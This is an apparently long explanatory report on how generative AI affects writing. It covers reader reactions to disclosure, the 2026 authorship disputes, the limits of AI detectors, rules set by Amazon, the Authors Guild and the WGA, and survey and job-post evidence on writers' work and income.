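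Being told that AI was used changes how people judge the work and the person behind it. Dibia also describes 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people who disclosed using AI lost some trust, even among participants who had already suspected it. In a study of paintings, 565 people rated the same pictures as less beautiful and less meaningful when the researchers called them AI-generated.

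A defender of the tool view can call this prejudice, which seems fair for judgments of beauty, since the picture hasn't changed. But readers have other reasons to care where a text came from. A condolence letter means less if the sender's assistant wrote it. People read a memoir of exile partly to learn what the exile noticed and how she came to understand it, and they would reasonably feel cheated if a model had supplied those things. They have less reason to mind in a puzzle mystery, where they mainly want fair clues.

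### Suspicion in book reviews

Outside experiments, books usually carry no label disclosing AI use, so readers have to guess. Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight nonfiction categories and had a language model score how strongly each reviewer suspected that an AI had written the book. A second model's scores for a sample of the reviews closely matched the first model's.

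Only 4.4% of these critical reviews raised the suspicion. The rate was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, but that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening came second with 5.7%, partly because reviewers had noticed authors who didn't seem to exist and pictures that looked AI-generated.

Some reviewers used "AI-generated" loosely, as an insult for a shallow or formulaic book. Others had evidence, and in a few cases several reviewers of the same book independently pointed to signs such as pasted chatbot replies. Reviewers who suspected AI complained about thin content and poor presentation more than other critical reviewers did. Perhaps AI made the books worse, or perhaps readers who dislike a book now blame AI. Dibia's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody established how the authors had written the books.

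A book's star rating can hide readers' suspicion of AI. The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half its critical reviews mentioned AI. Dibia deliberately collected more bad reviews than good ones and left out fiction, so the figures don't show what share of readers suspect AI or whether readers of novels react the same way.

### What the rules allow

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, lets authors use AI in all five ways, but since 2023 they have had to tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images and translations. They don't have to report AI-assisted work, which Amazon defines as content that the author created and then used AI to edit, refine or check. Brainstorming with a model also counts as assistance. Amazon doesn't show authors' reports to shoppers.

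Under Amazon's definition, text that a model drafted remains AI-generated even after substantial edits. A novelist who replaces 80% of the sentences in a model's draft of a chapter must still report it. If she wrote the chapter herself and had a model polish it almost beyond recognition, she can argue that she doesn't have to. The US Copyright Office takes nearly the opposite approach and looks at which expression in the finished text is the writer's. Amazon's test is easier for an author to apply, because she knows who wrote the first draft, but it's a poor guide to how much of the book she wrote.

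The Authors Guild, the largest professional organization for American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. To print it on a book, an author must declare that a person wrote the text, except for trivial amounts of AI text such as changes from a grammar checker. The mark covers only the text, so an author can still use a model for research or ideas. The Guild relies on the author's word, but it lists certified books publicly and can act against anyone who misuses the mark.

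Contracts can be stricter. The Guild's model clause for publishing agreements requires the author to disclose any AI-generated text in the manuscript, with a suggested limit of 5%. Some agents have clients promise not to use AI at all in creating their work. Read literally, that might rule out asking a chatbot for a plot twist.

| Use | Amazon's self-publishing service | "Human Authored" mark | Authors Guild's model clause |
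|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Allowed, no report | Allowed | Allowed |
| Feedback and ideas | Allowed, no report | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rewriting the author's passages | Allowed, no report if the model only refines them | Allowed only if the new text is trivial | Author discloses new text, up to 5% |
| Drafting from an outline | Allowed, author must report it | Not allowed | Not allowed above 5% |
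| Drafting from a premise | Allowed, author must report it | Not allowed | Not allowed above 5% |

The rules on rewriting are less settled than the table suggests. When a model rewrites a paragraph, it produces new sentences from the author's material, and it is unclear from the terms "refine" and "trivial" how many of those sentences she may keep.

Literary prizes have no common rule on AI. Rie Kudan and Philippe Jaenada both kept their awards after acknowledging some generated text, but neither had used much. The Caine Prize for African Writing added rules in November 2026, after a dispute over its winner. Publishers who submit stories and writers who reach the shortlist will have to make declarations about AI, and the organizers will issue a policy on AI use.

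### The disputes of 2026

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette published it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for the following spring. Readers had been raising alarms about the prose for months, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). In March 2026, The New York Times gave Hachette evidence that Ballard had relied heavily on AI. A day later, Hachette canceled the American edition and discontinued the British one.

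Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Ballard denies using AI and says an editor she had hired used it. If so, the model rewrote a book that a person had already written. Hachette didn't distinguish between writing a book with AI and rewriting one in its public statement. A spokesperson said the company "remains committed to protecting original creative expression and storytelling", according to Glynn's BBC report, *Publisher cancels horror novel's release over AI claims*.

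In September, an anonymous account on X said that Pangram, a commercial AI detector, had found Thélyson Orélien's debut novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying"), to be almost entirely AI-written. Orélien denied this, and his Canadian and French publishers defended him (Stargardter and Cheng, 2026, *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI*, Reuters). The Montreal newspaper La Presse then found plagiarism in two short pieces he had published in 2012 and 2013.

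Orélien admitted the plagiarism and apologized. He still maintained that he had written the novel himself, from his own wounds and those of other migrants, and called the racist harassment he had received unbearable, according to Reuters' *Haitian-Canadian author Thelyson Orelien denies use of AI, but admits past plagiarism* (2026). He says he finished a first draft in 2019 and used AI only for research.

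His Canadian publisher, Boréal, dropped him on October 21, after an outside analysis it had ordered of several versions of the manuscript found what Boréal called "AI markers". Boréal admitted that it doesn't know how much AI contributed and probably never will for certain (The Canadian Press, *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author*, 2026). On November 13 the German publisher Rowohlt announced that it would not publish its translation, which had been planned for spring 2027 (Knipphals, *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen*, 2026).

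The Caine Prize, by contrast, cleared its winner of using AI. Simbarashe Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the $10,000 award in October for "The Blue Fighter", a story about a family during the country's economic collapse. The Atlantic then reported that Pangram had classified the whole story as AI-generated, apart from lines quoted from another author's poem. Kundizeza said the story was entirely his own and drew on his life. On November 11 the prize announced that his award stood, after its reviewers had interviewed him and analyzed the metadata of his drafts, as Mutsaka (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*.

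Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, had already sold in several countries when her agent, Sara O'Keefe, withdrew her support because of concerns about AI. In a letter to colleagues, reposted by the publishing commentator Kathleen Schmidt, O'Keefe wrote that O'Connor Mertens had given her eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but that a "significant question-mark" remained. O'Connor Mertens denies using AI to write the book and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research prove she didn't, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Schmidt asks why the detector Pangram flagged the novel when two others hadn't.

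All four authors deny that they had AI write their books, so these disputes were about whether the author had told the truth. They did not test whether a publisher or jury would accept a novel that its author openly drafted with a model. Publishers have accepted generated text when the writer was open about it and made it part of the point, as Marche did in *Death of an Author* and Vara in "Ghosts". An openly AI-drafted novel that a publisher presents as an ordinary love story would be a harder test.

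Several of the accused writers are Black, and some people have asked whether accusers single out Black authors. Jerry Falade, a Nigerian-born novelist, lost an American deal worth more than $2 million after his agents raised concerns about AI. He says he used AI only for research and that the cancellation was racially motivated, according to The Week's *When bots write books* (2026). Bartlett (2026), in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, reports that the Caine case has raised the same concern. These cases can't show whether accusers are biased, because the public hears only about books somebody chose to test and then accused. A fairer check would be to run the same detector on every book on a season's longlists and publish all the results.

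### What a detector can establish

Early detectors mostly measured how predictable a text's words were. Newer ones, such as Pangram, are trained on many examples of human and AI-generated writing. Both kinds analyze only the finished text.

In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the detector Pangram identified 97% of the excerpts that models had written from ordinary prompts, and another detector, GPTZero, identified 91%. At the threshold the researchers used, neither labeled a human excerpt as AI. After the models were fine-tuned, Pangram identified only 3% of their excerpts and GPTZero identified none. A high score is therefore strong evidence that a model wrote a text like those produced from ordinary prompts, but a low score doesn't rule out AI. If a novelist fine-tuned a model on her own thirty books, its output might well go undetected.

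Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human excerpts, but these came from a small group of writers trained in American programs, so we can't tell from them how often it would wrongly flag a Zimbabwean short story or a novel in French. Earlier detectors had serious trouble with unfamiliar kinds of writing. Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven of them wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, whose plainer vocabulary made the text easier to predict.

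Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations when a prize tests every entry for AI use. More than 7,800 writers entered the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Farook (2026) gives this figure in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, which announced a review of the winning stories after allegations of AI use. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 97% of AI stories and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

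| AI stories among 7,800 entries | AI stories flagged | Human stories flagged | Share of flagged writers who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 757 | 70 | 8% |
| 1% | 76 | 77 | 50% |

If the detector wrongly flagged only one human-written story in a thousand, it would flag about eight innocent writers instead of more than seventy. That would be a big improvement, but the error rate would be acceptable only if organizers treated a flag as a reason to ask questions, not as proof.

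Detectors have particular difficulty telling drafting from editing, the distinction that matters most to authorship. Van Nuenen found that models that rewrite people's own stories push them toward a common style. A writer who composed every paragraph and then had a model polish them all could therefore get much the same score as one who gave the model only a premise. The error rates from the blind experiment don't cover such cases, because none of its excerpts mixed human and AI work. A detector also can't reveal that a model supplied the plot if the writer worded it herself.

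### What drafts and metadata can establish

File metadata is information a program stores about a document, such as when someone created it, who last saved it and how long it was open. Together with a series of drafts, it can show a chapter growing over several months, with false starts and sentences that the writer later cut. It can also show four thousand words appearing in one minute, which looks suspicious, though the writer may have pasted them from another file, such as a typed-up notebook. Someone who retypes a chatbot's chapter by hand leaves a record that looks like ordinary writing.

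Earlier drafts are better evidence than a detector score of whether a model drafted a text or only edited it. If an early version contains the author's own rough paragraphs and a later one contains smoother versions of the same points, a model may have edited the text but probably didn't invent it. A draft's date can matter even more. No language model could have written a coherent novel in 2019, so a file reliably dated to that year that closely matched Orélien's published text would all but clear him of having had AI draft it. According to Boréal, he and the publisher began assembling a record of how he wrote the book, and he then ended the process. His decision doesn't settle the question, since a man facing threats and harassment may have other reasons to stop.

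A writer can fake an early draft by asking a model for a rougher version of a finished chapter. It would be harder to fake years of dated files and emails and then answer detailed questions about them. Interviews can also show whether the writer had reasons for her choices, which files can't. A novelist who can explain why a character lies about the boat, and which earlier chapter she changed as a result, has given better evidence of authorship than any AI-detector score.

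People draw different conclusions from similar records. The Caine Prize accepted Kundizeza's drafts and interviews over Pangram's result, while O'Connor Mertens's eleven drafts didn't persuade her agent. The agent may have had good but unstated reasons. A writer can't know in advance how much proof will be enough, but keeping dated drafts is still the best protection.

### Whether writers should disclose their use of AI

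In June 2025, more than 70 authors, including Lauren Groff and Dennis Lehane, published an open letter asking the largest American publishers to promise never to release books "created by machines". They also wanted publishers to keep human staff and audiobook narrators, and to refuse books written with AI tools trained on copyrighted work without consent or payment. More than 1,100 people signed the accompanying petition within a day, according to Michigan Public's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI*. Only Simon & Schuster replied to the broadcaster in time for its report. The publisher said it took the concerns seriously and was protecting its authors' intellectual property, but it didn't make the promise the letter asked for.

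The signatories asked publishers to refuse AI books, which goes further than asking authors to disclose them. But publishers can't refuse what they don't know about, so the policy would depend on authors' honesty. It would also need to define more clearly which books it covers. "Created by machines" plainly covers a novel generated from a premise, but the request about AI tools could be read to cover a novel whose author used a chatbot to check commas, since most models were trained on copyrighted books.

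The case for telling readers about AI use is that they can't tell how a book was written before they buy it, and the experiments with labels show that many of them care. Disclosure also protects writers who don't use AI, because readers who know that some authors hide it may start to suspect everyone. Publishers also have reason to want the truth, since they vouch for the author to booksellers and prize juries. Boréal said that Orélien's case raised a fundamental question of trust between authors and publishers.

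Writers who object to disclosure have good evidence that it will hurt them. Readers mark a text down when they learn that AI was involved, even if it only helped with editing, and on social media a modest admission can quickly turn into an accusation that the author didn't write the book. Entangled Text, a company that sells writing software, reports in *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) that Coral Hart advises authors who use AI not to disclose it. A label also burdens honest writers most, because a careful writer who mentions her grammar checker may lose readers, while someone who generates a whole novel and denies it faces no penalty unless she is caught.

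This is a strong argument against a single "made with AI" label, which would put a novel checked for grammar in the same category as a generated one. It's a weaker argument for not disclosing AI use at all. If a publisher asks whether a model drafted any of a book and the writer hides that it did, she risks her contract and deprives the publisher of a fair choice about what to buy.

A short statement of what the model did would treat writers more fairly. Readers would learn something different from "I wrote every sentence and used a language model to check the grammar" than from "a language model drafted this book from my outline, and I revised it". They might still penalize the first writer a little, and nobody has yet shown how much less they would penalize her than the second. Researchers could test this by giving readers the same novel with five different notes on the copyright page.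 Until then, a writer who has used AI only for proofreading has little to gain from announcing it to the public, but she should answer truthfully if her publisher or a prize jury asks.

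## How writers' tasks and contracts are changing

The disputes over *Shy Girl* and the Caine Prize concerned fiction, but many people who write for a living produce blog posts, speeches, manuals or other people's memoirs. These writers have adopted language models more readily than novelists have, and some say clients now pay them to correct text rather than write it.

### What writers use models for

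Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge, surveyed 258 published British novelists and 74 literary agents and publishing staff between February and May 2025. A third of the novelists used AI in their writing process, mostly for tasks they considered non-creative, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. About 20% used it to look up facts, and about 8% used it to edit text they had written without it.

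Collett also asked how they felt about different uses. The share who felt "extremely negative" was 30% for finding facts, 43% for editing, 87% for writing short sections and 97% for writing whole novels. The biggest increase is between editing and writing short sections, where a model starts to supply the sentences.

*A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) reports a larger survey that summer of 1,190 writing professionals and 291 fiction authors. Gotham Ghostwriters, an American ghostwriting agency, commissioned it, and writers' associations, newsletters and a few publishers shared it with their networks. Among the professionals, 61% used AI at least sometimes. The figure was 68% for book ghostwriters, 60% for copywriters and 44% for journalists. Fiction authors were more divided, with 23% using AI every day and 49% never using it.

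Of the professionals who used AI, 63% (about 38% of all the professionals) had it generate text that they then edited. Only 7% of users published generated text without significant editing. Respondents weren't asked whether the AI generated a paragraph or a whole article, or whether they gave it a detailed outline or a one-line request, so their answers don't show how many of them could claim to have written the result.

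One book ghostwriter described uploading more than ten hours of interviews with a client, then using AI to help draft an outline and match the client's voice. Even without AI, the client was paying someone else to write the book.

Australian authors reported much less use. For *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025) surveyed 419 volunteers from the Australian Society of Authors, including some illustrators, in November and December 2024. Only 75 had ever used generative AI in their work, and a quarter of those had used it for writing.

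### What they say it has cost them

| Who answered | Use AI | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 258 British novelists (University of Cambridge) | 33% | 39% say AI has reduced their income |
| 1,190 writing professionals (Bernoff) | 61% | 40% of the 806 freelancers and small-agency workers say AI has reduced their income |
| 419 Australian authors and illustrators (Liang and colleagues) | 18% | 7% are certain AI has cost them work, and 18% think it possible |

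The British and Australian surveys measured different things, so the smaller Australian losses are hard to compare with the British ones. The British figure covers all of a novelist's income, including the copywriting and translation that many depend on. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022. The Australian survey asked about lost job opportunities and let people say how sure they were. It also took place a few months earlier, and more than a quarter of respondents were 65 or older.

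All three groups were gloomy about the future. Just over half of the British novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 85% expected it to reduce their income. Romance writers seemed the most exposed. Two-thirds of everyone Collett surveyed called them "extremely threatened". In Bernoff's survey, 73% of the professionals expected fewer opportunities for writers within five years. Of the Australians, 70% thought it at least possible that AI would displace some of their current paid work.

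These figures show what respondents believe, and respondents may not represent writers in general. Writers chose whether to take part, and those with strong feelings about AI had more reason to do so. Writers who have already left the profession are also unlikely to belong to an authors' society or read a newsletter for ghostwriters, so the surveys may miss some of the people AI has hurt most.

Writers can also be wrong about why their income fell. A copywriter whose client stops calling rarely learns whether the client switched to ChatGPT, found someone cheaper or cut the marketing budget. She may wrongly blame AI or overlook its effect. Job postings and payment records are better evidence of whether AI caused the loss.

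Secondhand reports are even harder to interpret. In Bernoff's survey, 43% of the professionals personally knew a writer who had lost a job because of AI, but only 10% of those at companies and larger agencies said their own organization had laid off writers because it expected AI to make the others more productive. Both figures could be accurate, because dozens of respondents may know the same laid-off writer.

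### Why heavy users worry less

Bernoff sorted the professionals by how much they used AI. "Advanced" users worked with it daily and gave it at least six kinds of task each week. "Basic" users gave it three to five kinds, and "dabblers" used it occasionally or for one or two. "Nonusers" included people who rarely used it.

| | Advanced | Basic | Dabblers | Nonusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI is good for the profession | 57% | 45% | 25% | 3% |
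| Expect fewer opportunities for writers | 51% | 67% | 76% | 82% |
| Have considered quitting because of AI | 22% | 27% | 26% | 24% |
| Freelancers whose income rose because of AI | 25% | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Freelancers whose income fell because of AI | 31% | 36% | 42% | 44% |
| Median income | $120,100 | $100,000 | $101,200 | $73,400 |

Advanced users may be less worried because AI has helped them. In this group, 92% said it made them more productive. A quarter of the freelancers among them said it had raised their income, but more reported a fall.

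Dislike of AI could also be the cause, because people who already dislike it are less likely to adopt it. Many nonusers object to things that trying the software wouldn't change. For instance, 94% were very concerned that companies train models on copyrighted work without permission. When Bernoff scored respondents on how much they used AI, the largest group scored at or near zero, which looks more like refusal than a gradual loss of interest.

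Income and occupation complicate the comparison further. Writers with well-paid corporate clients have less to fear than those writing cheap web copy, whether or not they use AI. In *AI writer survey results* (2025), Bernoff says he thinks it more likely that the best-paid writers adopt AI than that AI makes writers well paid. His figures support him, because dabblers earned slightly more than basic users. If using AI raised incomes, basic users should have earned more.

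Heavy users were nearly as likely as nonusers to have considered giving up writing or editing because of AI, which is the best reason not to take their optimism at face value.

Users and nonusers also disagreed about what readers should know. Nearly all nonusers wanted labels on AI-generated content (97%) and on content made "with the aid of AI" (91%). Among advanced users, 55% wanted labels on AI-generated content and only 25% wanted them on content made with AI's aid. Advanced users evidently see a much bigger difference than nonusers do between getting a model's help and having it write the text.

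Holloway reports in *News Summary* that the survey's 2026 edition again found a deep divide between the two groups. Gotham Ghostwriters said the new edition would measure how attitudes had shifted. But to show that using AI makes writers less worried, researchers would have to question the same writers before and after they start using it. If different people answer each year, attitudes can appear to change when nobody has changed their mind.

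### From writing text to checking it

A freelancer may end up working with AI text without choosing to use a model. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes clients who generate a draft, notice that it sounds like a machine or contains mistakes, and hire someone to fix it for less than they used to pay for original work. The paper draws on interviews from an unfinished study and gives no figures, so it can't show how common this practice is.

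Translators went through the same change earlier. As machine translation improved, agencies increasingly asked them to correct its output, a job known as post-editing, and paid less for it than for translating from scratch. Yet correcting a text can take more care than writing one, because an error is harder to notice in a fluent sentence than in a clumsy one, even when the sentence says the opposite of the original. Claude Haiku made this kind of error when it reversed "drawbacks" and "benefits" in its rewrite of the student's essay.

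Rajpal worries more about skill. Freelancers mostly learn by doing paid work, so a content writer who spends her days removing a model's mistakes gets less practice at writing. If models later make fewer mistakes, she may lose the correcting work too, without having become a better writer. This prediction is plausible for beginners, but an experienced editor might reply that correcting other people's prose taught her a great deal about her own.

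The change also affects who can claim to be the author. A freelancer who rewrites much of a client's generated draft has a better claim to authorship than the client whose name goes on it, but a freelancer who only removes errors is an editor. Rajpal asks who should be accountable when a client delivers the repaired text as their own work, but doesn't answer.

Hasan (2026) argues in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* that freelancers face pressure from competitors as well as clients. Between May and August 2025, Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers recruited through personal contacts, referrals and Facebook groups. Nine worked in marketing and writing, and most of the others were designers or software developers. Twenty-one said they used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 said both.

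Eleven of those 16 thought AI would mainly replace other people, such as beginners, people who did simple tasks or people in another trade. One digital marketer said AI would replace "those who cannot do anything", while people who were fairly good could use it to get more done. Heavy users may also worry less because using AI lets them feel that they are among the people it won't replace.

Hasan doubts that these freelancers are safe, and calls their situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the work looks easier and its price falls. A marketer whom Hasan calls Israt Jahan said that clients offered her less and told her, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can bargain this way without using AI, and even if they are wrong about what it can do.

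Only three of the 30 described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Among the Australian authors, just 1% were certain that someone had asked them to accept lower pay on the assumption that they would use AI. The difference may arise because a client can replace a freelancer on an online platform within minutes, while a publisher who wants a particular novelist's next book can't get it from anyone else.

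### AI tools at publishing houses

Novelists who avoid AI may still find that their publishers use it. In October 2026, Wired published complaints from best-selling authors, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. One found that the marketing copy for a novel included quotations that weren't in the book, and said the publisher "gaslit" them when they complained, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*. Others suspected publishers of using AI to write marketing copy or make revisions, some of which didn't entirely make sense. One asked why authors should stay with a traditional publisher that uses AI to do its work when they could do that themselves.

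Employees of the five largest American publishers were wary too. Staff at Macmillan recalled a welcome party in 2024 for a chatbot called NOA, which the company encouraged them to use for emails, market research and performance goals. Macmillan later dropped NOA and is now trying to introduce Google's Gemini. A spokesperson told Wired that the company's leaders had not directed anyone to use Gemini in any part of the publishing process, including judging agents' submission letters.

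We can't tell from a handful of anonymous complaints how often publishers use AI on the books themselves, but some use of AI is common in the industry. Publishers Weekly reported that nearly half of the book industry professionals who answered a Book Industry Study Group survey in 2025 used AI at work, and that 98% had significant concerns about it. The industry analyst Jane Friedman thinks big publishers will inevitably use their own AI systems for all kinds of tasks, partly because sales and publicity staff can't read every book they handle (Friedman, in *Authors Guild adds a new AI clause to their model contract*).

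An editor's revisions can put a model's sentences into a novel. This is more serious than false quotations in an advertisement, which embarrass the author but don't change her book. Mia Ballard says an editor did this to *Shy Girl*, though she had hired that editor herself. An author who accepts such changes without knowing their source could sincerely but wrongly promise that a person wrote every line.

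### How screenwriters protected their credit

American film and television writers have the strongest contractual protection. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, AI can't be a "writer" because it isn't a person. Text that AI produces therefore isn't "literary material", the agreement's term for the scripts, stories and other writing it covers (*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI*, 2023).

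This definition affects writers' pay and credit. Suppose a studio generates a screenplay and hires a writer to rewrite it. A rewrite normally pays less than a first draft, and the author of an earlier script may be entitled to share the credit. Under the agreement, however, the studio must pay the writer at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the supplement for a writer who starts from nothing. The Guild doesn't count the generated script when it decides on credit. The studio also can't use that script to deny the writer "separated rights", which let the creator of an original story keep certain rights in it and earn money from sequels. A second writer who later revises the first writer's version earns a rewriting fee, and the first writer's version counts toward credit.

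Rajpal's freelancers may do much the same job as this screenwriter, but they earn a reduced fee for correcting a draft, while the screenwriter earns the full fee for writing one. Freelancers can't easily win similar terms, because American antitrust law generally prevents self-employed people from bargaining collectively over what they charge.

The agreement's protections apply only to generated text that nobody has yet published or used, so a studio might try to avoid them by publishing an AI-written novella and then hiring someone to "adapt" it. The companies also promised not to publish generated material for that purpose.

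A writer needs the company's permission to use AI. The company can't require her to use a program that writes material for her, but it can require her to use one that checks for plagiarism. In Bernoff's survey, by contrast, 14% of those asked whose decision it was that they should use AI for writing said their managers required it.

The company must also tell a writer if any material it gives her contains AI text. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence* says this includes AI-generated notes on a script. These clauses don't require anyone to tell the audience about it.

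If a writer uses AI with the company's consent, the agreement treats the resulting script as literary material, even if it includes generated text. The clause doesn't limit how much of the script the model may supply. A screenwriter could therefore keep several scenes that a model drafted and still be paid and credited as their writer. Ted Chiang would say she hadn't written them, and the US Copyright Office would exclude the generated wording from copyright. Studios need to own their scripts, which helps explain why they kept the right to refuse any use of AI that could weaken the copyright.

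So the agreement ensures that a human is credited but, like a ghostwriting contract, doesn't establish who made the creative choices. It is still valuable because studios no longer have a financial reason to generate a poor first draft and call the real writing a rewrite.

The agreement that runs from May 2026 to May 2030 keeps all of these rules and adds one about training. A company must notify the Guild in writing if it sells an outside firm a license to train a commercial, publicly available AI system on writers' scripts so that the system can create new material. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, including any payment to writers (WGA 2026). The clause doesn't guarantee writers a payment or let them refuse the training. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the Guild's summary "fairly light" on AI.

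The new rule doesn't apply if a studio trains its own model on scripts it already owns. The Guild would have to ask about such training at the meetings on AI that each company has agreed to hold at least twice a year at the Guild's request.

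## Whether writers are losing work and income

The screenwriters' agreement sets a minimum fee for each script, but it doesn't require studios to order more scripts. A writer who makes every creative choice herself and works twice as fast with a language model can still earn less, because her income also depends on how much writing people want to buy.

### When a tool replaces writers and when it helps them

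Economists call a tool a substitute for a worker if it lowers demand for her labor, and a complement if it raises that demand. *AI and jobs*, a review of the research by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), gives the examples of self-checkout machines, which can replace cashiers, and autopilot, which makes a pilot's work more valuable. The same tool can be either, depending on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper.

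Suppose 100 copywriters each write 10 blog posts a month and charge $200 a post. Language models then let each of them write 20 in the same time, and competition pushes the price down to $100. If clients still want 1,000 posts a month, they need only 50 writers. If the lower price leads clients to buy 2,000, all 100 writers keep working, but each writes twice as many posts for the same $2,000. Writers as a group earn more only if clients buy more than 2,000. In all of these cases, the writers might still count as authors of every post.

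A copywriter who doubles her output before her rivals do will probably earn more, since 10 extra posts hardly affect the price. She loses that advantage when the other 99 catch up, a problem Hasan described among Bangladeshi freelancers. Novelists face a similar limit. Some romance readers would welcome twice as many books from a favorite author, but faster writing doesn't give readers as a whole more time to read.

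Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that wages can rise when a tool takes over the parts of a job that need the least expertise, and fall when it lets more people do work that only experts could do before. Copywriters' wages could therefore rise if models check their facts, but fall if models write passable copy for shop owners, who may then no longer need to hire a copywriter.

### Commissioned writing

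In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients pay freelancers to do (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026). Content writing made up 14.5% of more than 36,000 sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork job posts in the first half of 2026. For professional and business writing, the shares were 10.2% and 0.4%.

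Those gaps don't show that ChatGPT took work from anyone. Many people who ask a chatbot to draft something would never have hired a freelancer for it, and a two-minute conversation counts as much in these figures as a job post that could lead to weeks of work.

The change over time is better evidence. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Over the following year, their share of all posts dropped by another 0.57 percentage points, nearly a third of their remaining share.

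Even so, what people do with ChatGPT predicts changes in freelance work only roughly. Chin and colleagues matched 63 kinds of work between ChatGPT conversations and Upwork. Among 43 of them, those relatively common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and those relatively rare gained share. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern. Web development lost the most share in the latest year, though it accounted for less than half a percent of the ChatGPT conversations.

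The report also found gains for freelancers, but few of them went to writers. Clients offered fixed budgets about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects of the same kind posted in the same month. They offered hourly rates only about 1.5% higher, but the freelancers they hired by the hour worked about 41% more hours, so the projects seem to be bigger rather than better paid. Much of the growth in AI-related work is in video, marketing automation and building AI into software. AI-generated written content made up a smaller share of AI-related projects in 2025 than in 2023.

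OpenAI and Upwork both have reason to prefer reassuring findings about freelancers, which makes the reported fall in content writing more believable. But the report doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes after 2023.

Several earlier studies used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared job posts for work that AI could plausibly automate, including writing and coding, with posts for work that needs manual skills. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as a weak economy, cancels out. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they used 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023.

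In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Ole Teutloff and colleagues sorted about three million job posts into 116 groups of skills. They used GPT-4o to classify whether language models could replace each skill, and compared demand after ChatGPT's release with the level expected from the earlier trend. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou instead compared the work histories of Upwork freelancers in exposed and less exposed occupations.

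| Study | What it measured | Estimated change for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts, compared with manual work | 30% fewer |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Job posts, compared with the expected trend | 20–50% fewer, for skills such as writing and translation |
| Hui and colleagues | Each freelancer's jobs and earnings, compared with less exposed occupations | 2% fewer jobs and 5% lower earnings a month |

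The estimates differ so much partly because a fall in job posts isn't the same as a fall in what each writer earns. Suppose clients used to post 100 writing jobs a month for 100 writers, and now they post 70. If 25 writers quit, the remaining 75 each have only about 7% fewer jobs on average. The average loss per freelancer can therefore look small if it leaves out those who quit. A study by Liu and colleagues, summarized by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found that the numbers of writing jobs and active writers both fell after ChatGPT's release, and that jobs fell faster.

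The jobs that disappeared also seem to have been smaller. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest fall in short jobs, and Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining job posts tended to be more complex and better paid. If clients stop posting ten $30 product descriptions but keep posting one $900 report, the number of posts drops by 91% while the money offered drops by only 25%.

The choice of comparison also affects the result. If clients moved money from blog posts to video after 2022, job posts for video would rise while those for writing fell, and the gap between them would overstate what writers lost. Difference-in-differences also can't remove a shock that hit writing specifically. Companies that had spent heavily on online marketing during the pandemic may have cut their blogs first when money got tighter. Demirci and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation, because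 job posts fell more for the kinds of work that people were searching for together with ChatGPT, which is hard to explain by marketing budgets alone.

Skill gave writers less protection than one might expect. Hui and colleagues found that highly rated freelancers lost work too, though some of those estimates could be due to chance. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for novices fell even in the kinds of work that AI complements, so new freelancers couldn't simply switch to that work.

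All three studies cover only the first months after ChatGPT appeared, when its prose was much worse than that of current models. The decline in content writing appears to have continued in the newer Upwork figures.

### What the official employment figures leave out

In *Writers and Authors*, updated in November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of jobs for writers and authors will barely fall, dropping by about 500 between 2025 and 2035 from about 140,300. It had previously projected 4% growth from 2024 to 2034. The bureau now expects AI to reduce demand for writers, while online media, advertising and reading for pleasure continue to support some of them. It still expects about 11,900 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupations.

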